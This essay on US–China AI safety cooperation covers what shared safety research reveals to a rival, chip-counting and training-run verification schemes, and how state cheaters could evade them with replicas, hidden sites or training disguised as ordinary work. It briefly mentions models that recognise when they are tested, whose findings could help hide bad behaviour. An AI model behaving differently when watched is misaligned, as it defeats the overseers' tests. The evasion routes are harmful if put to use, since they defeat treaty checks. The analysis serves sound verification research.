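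The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading Chinese laboratory, tested American and Chinese models in July 2025 and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. It found no models in the red zone, but it could not rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical dangers. The laboratory was already testing for dangers that worry the US government, and it found reason for concern about models from both countries.

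Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures do not show how current ones compare. China Daily reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on capability benchmarks in October 2026, down from 15% earlier in the year. Scores bunch together when tests become too easy, so 3% probably understates the gap. But if Chinese models are nearly as capable and still have weaker safeguards, the safeguards account for more of the difference in danger between the two countries' models than they did in 2025.

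### What a rival can learn from shared research

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues use the case to explain when rivals can share safety technology. An accidental explosion would have endangered both countries, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

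AI safety research is often hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model how to answer, made models both better behaved and far more useful. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperating with a rival: it could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They think verification methods and written protocols are easier to cooperate on than joint infrastructure and evaluations.

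**Evaluation methods** can reveal how to make a model perform better, because a tester has to draw out a model's full ability to find the worst it can do. Researchers discovered, for instance, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products. A good test of cyberattack skills also gives a rival a target to train towards, and may show which of one's own systems are vulnerable. Tests for false or biased answers reveal much less. Sheehan's proposal on models that recognise when they are being tested falls in between. A developer could use the findings to hide bad behaviour better, but each side needs them to trust its own results. Exchanging "best practices", as Bessent proposes, is safer than testing each other's models together, because neither side needs access to the other's systems.

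**Incident reporting** reveals little if the two sides share only a definition and a standard form, or start with incidents that are already public, as Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested. A full technical account of an attack could help someone repeat it, as could a detailed warning sent through the channel.

**The security of model weights** is an awkward subject because each government has reason to protect its own companies' weights and to steal the other's. The two sides could discuss general standards without revealing the details of locks, networks and staff checks that would help a thief. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, published such a scheme in 2024, listing 38 ways to steal weights and defining five levels of protection. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest methods that would let an outsider confirm that a company meets a standard without seeing its defences.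 Weight security matters less for the many Chinese models whose weights are free to download.

**Safeguards against biological misuse** can be dangerous to share in full, because a list of the questions a model must refuse shows which steps in making a weapon are hard. Developers can share methods without the list. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material about biological threats from the text they used to train models. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the subject, even after 300 million words or word fragments of relevant text. The method suits open-weight models, whose users can remove ordinary safeguards, and publishing it gave China nothing that could help build a weapon. The method does not stop a user from pasting dangerous material into the model's prompt.

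Sharing **verification technology** reveals the least about AI itself, because the technology is meant to confirm what a developer has already claimed. It can still expose hardware designs and the security of data centres. A partner could also hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance later, so Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find faults. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that research on verification could also help people evade the restrictions.

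Joint work on verification also has the best precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of checking a limit on the size of tests. The two countries had set the limit in 1974 but ratified it only in 1990, after agreeing on better checks.

One objection to this sharing is that the United States would give more than it received, because it leads in frontier models and has more safety researchers. That is a good reason to withhold methods that improve performance, but a weak reason to withhold a method that makes a Chinese open model less useful to terrorists, since Americans would be among the people it protected. Another objection is that governments use technical standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues agree that this happens but consider Chinese misuse of standards bodies the exception.

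Export law on both sides may also restrict what researchers can share. American rules largely exempt published work, so publication is the simplest legal way to share, but it makes an American laboratory's work available to everyone, not just China. China has proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to its own export control list, according to EconoTimes. The ministries responsible want to keep AI from escaping control or spreading improperly. They promise to allow normal exchanges, but a Chinese laboratory might still need a licence to explain a safety method to Americans.

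### How inspectors could catch a banned training run

Shared research would not show whether the other side was obeying a limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that governments may want to know this before they restrict their own companies. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, and that AI has no equivalent that would detect harm in advance. But the largest models still need thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

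*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) turned this into a detailed plan. Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind. If two countries agreed that nobody may train a model above a certain size without approval, Shavit's scheme would check compliance in three places.

The first is the chip, which holds a piece of the model's weights in its memory during training. At random moments, built-in software would save a copy of that piece and record its hash, or digital fingerprint. If the timing were predictable, a cheat could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

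The second is the data centre, where the developer would keep a full record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would later choose a chip and ask for the record of the training that produced its hash. They would then repeat small parts of that training to check whether the record leads to the weights behind the hash. Because the weights depend on everything earlier in the run, a sample from a single chip can reveal the whole run.

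The third is the supply chain. Inspectors need a register of who owns every chip, because otherwise a cheat could train models on chips the inspectors don't know about.

An inspector would confirm a chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. A government that did not want foreigners in its data centres could send the selected chips to a neutral site. Shavit estimated that about 232,000 inspections a year would be enough to catch a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in a world with 10 million advanced chips. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency's 280 inspectors in 2021.

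### What 300 inspections can find

The calculation is the same as for random checks on drones. Suppose a country declares a million AI chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, to break the rules. If an inspector picks 300 chips at random, the chance that none of them is among the 10,000 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used to break the rules.

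If a share *q* of the chips are used to break the rules, *n* inspections find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, *n* has to be about 3/*q*. The total number of chips does not matter as long as it is large, so 300 inspections would be enough even for 10 million chips if 1% of them were used this way. But a training run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger stock. In Shavit's table, catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations takes 7 inspections a year if the owner has 1,000 chips, 771 if it has 100,000 and about 77,000 if it has 10 million.

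His full formula also allows for a chip that was used to break the rules but happens to have saved no copy of the weights. If a chip saves a copy every ten days on average, the chance that it has saved at least one in a month is 1 − e⁻³, or 95%. The inspector's 300 checks would then have about a 94% chance of succeeding, instead of 95%.

Other problems are much worse, as the invented case of the 10,000 guilty chips shows.

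| What the cheat does | Guilty share of declared chips | Chance that 300 inspections find one |
|---|---|---|
| Uses 10,000 declared chips | 1% | 95% |
| Moves half of the run to a hidden site | 0.5% | 78% |
| Needs only 1,250 chips because algorithms have improved | 0.125% | 31% |
| Moves the whole run to a hidden site | 0% | 0% |

The third row is realistic. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a run that needs 10,000 chips today will need 1,250 in two years, and the inspector will have to check about 2,400 chips for the same confidence. Governments could respond by lowering the limit, but the lower limit would apply to many more companies and universities.

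No amount of sampling helps with the last row, because the inspector can draw only from chips she knows about.

### Finding the chips that nobody declared

A register of new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make their fast memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a data centre. The US has influence over most of this supply chain, but China would have to let inspectors into the growing part within its borders, where Huawei designs its own AI chips.

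Existing chips are harder to register. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced so far, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million would still be unaccounted for. Some of these are probably in China without American permission. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in the previous year, with a central estimate of 140,000. Beijing could declare such chips under a treaty, but it would have to admit how it got them. An amnesty for chips declared at the start would make that easier.

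Satellite images can reveal large hidden data centres, but smaller ones are harder to identify. A data centre with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four below that level. The cooling units of a 1,000-chip data centre look like those of a hospital or hotel, and a 100-chip installation fits inside a shipping container.

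Electricity records have the same weakness. AI chips draw a lot of power at a steady rate, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. An American inspector would also need a Chinese utility's cooperation to see the records. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Better algorithms therefore make a banned training run harder to detect. When the run needs 1,250 chips instead of 10,000, inspectors are less likely to find it by sampling, and the building that houses it no longer stands out.

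Inspectors can also be fooled at sites they know about. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already left, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, conclude that inspectors should switch machines on, examine the stickers and check the identity of everyone present.

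They also rate methods that do not require a visit. Video inspection is cheaper than a visit but only moderately effective, because AI can fake the footage. They rate two newer ideas highly. In the first, an inspector could demand at short notice that an owner send back certain chips. In the second, a trusted server could send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. The timing method works only if nobody has extracted the secret key with which the chip signs its replies.

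Avellar and Grunewald think all these methods could be working within about a year. But they assess the methods as tools for export controls, where the seller can refuse further sales to a customer who won't cooperate. A government with its own chip factories and hackers would be a harder opponent.

### Checking what a declared chip is doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to find out what the chips are running without learning a company's secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical: security features inside the chip, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

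Inspectors would use the technical methods to account for how chips were used. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which makes 300,000 chip-days, and a banned training run would take 50,000. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 280,000 chip-days, the remaining 20,000 are too few for the banned run. However, a developer could hide banned work by overstating how much computation its permitted work needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, notes that chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that officially took 10²⁵ operations might really have used 50% more, and an inspector would have to determine whether the extra operations were repeated calculations or hidden work.

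Researchers have recently tried to make the measurements harder to fake. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records all of a cluster's traffic in a way both sides can trust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current an Nvidia H200 draws. The related test data include training hidden inside the ordinary work of answering users, a method a cheating party would try.

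Slowing the connections between chips could also make large training runs impractical. Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a chip that answers users' questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The data centre could still serve customers, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. But researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, so the limit may not work for long.

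The most ambitious method is secure hardware that proves a claim about a model without revealing the model itself. Both governments would first approve a test program. The chip would run only that program on the hidden model, then sign a short result, such as "this model passed" or "this run stayed below the limit". Nvidia already sells chips with a basic version of this protection, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist attacks by a determined state.

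The two countries would also have to trust the company that made the chip. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied the allegation. Beijing is unlikely to rely on an American chip to verify American compliance, and Washington would have the same objection to a Huawei chip. Separate devices that engineers from both countries have designed and examined would avoid part of this problem.

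### How long the methods would take to prepare

Most of the estimates in the table are from Scher and Thiergart in November 2024. The estimate for signal timing is from Avellar and Grunewald.

| Method | What it can show | Time needed | Main way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | How many chips a declared site has | None, given access | Replicas, hidden sites |
| Signal timing | That a chip is within a certain distance | About 1 year | Stealing the chip's key |
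| Register of training records | What the owner claims to have run | Under 1 year | False or missing entries |
| Sensors for power and traffic | Whether activity fits the claim | 1–2 years | Disguising the activity |
| Slow links between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train together | 1–2 years | Training methods that need less traffic |
| Repeating parts of a run | Whether the records are true | 1–5 years | Records built to pass the check |
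| Data centre that both sides trust | A safe place to repeat the runs | 1–6 years | Leaks, hidden flaws |
| Secure processor beside each chip | What the chip is doing, without revealing secrets | 2–5 years | Tampering |

Most of these estimates are two years old, but they assume strong political support, so the methods are not two years closer to being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found in April that the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters inside chips and proofs of training, were still in research and development. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI with confidence, but that a cheating state could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

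Methods that rely on people are available sooner. A banned training run needs engineers, and any of them could report it. Whistleblowing would probably work less well in China, where an engineer who told foreigners about a secret government project would risk prison, though an American who revealed a classified project could also be prosecuted. Baker and colleagues accept that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

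Access for inspectors can replace missing verification technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in 2025, would station inspectors permanently in declared data centres and require owners to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Monitoring would begin at the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Satellites can reliably find only sites at least about 600 times that size, so the draft depends almost entirely on its register of chips. Neither Trump nor Xi has offered anything close to these terms, which would require an American company to stop work whenever a Chinese inspector remained unconvinced.

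A limit on deploying models would be harder to check than a limit on training them. Copies of a finished model can run on small, separate groups of chips, and Shavit acknowledges that anyone who has the weights can copy them undetected. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one closely watched data centre. This might work for a closed American model, but not for a Chinese model that anyone can download. Any rule for open models has to apply before release, so the tests that Abiri and Bessent have in mind matter more than later checks.

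Even perfect verification would prove only that developers had followed a technical rule. Baker and colleagues caution that someone still has to show that the rule makes people safer. For example, a limit on compute would not stop a small model from helping to make a pathogen, and a model that passed every agreed test might still have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for.

The two governments could test verification methods before they agree on any limit. They could set up a small cluster of older chips in a neutral country and train a public model on it, so that neither side risked revealing secrets. One team would hide a forbidden training run among ordinary work and the other would try to find it, then they would swap roles. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and simulated attacks of this kind. Such a trial would give both countries some of the data that Lewis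 says negotiators lack, without requiring Trump to accept guardrails or Xi to admit inspectors.
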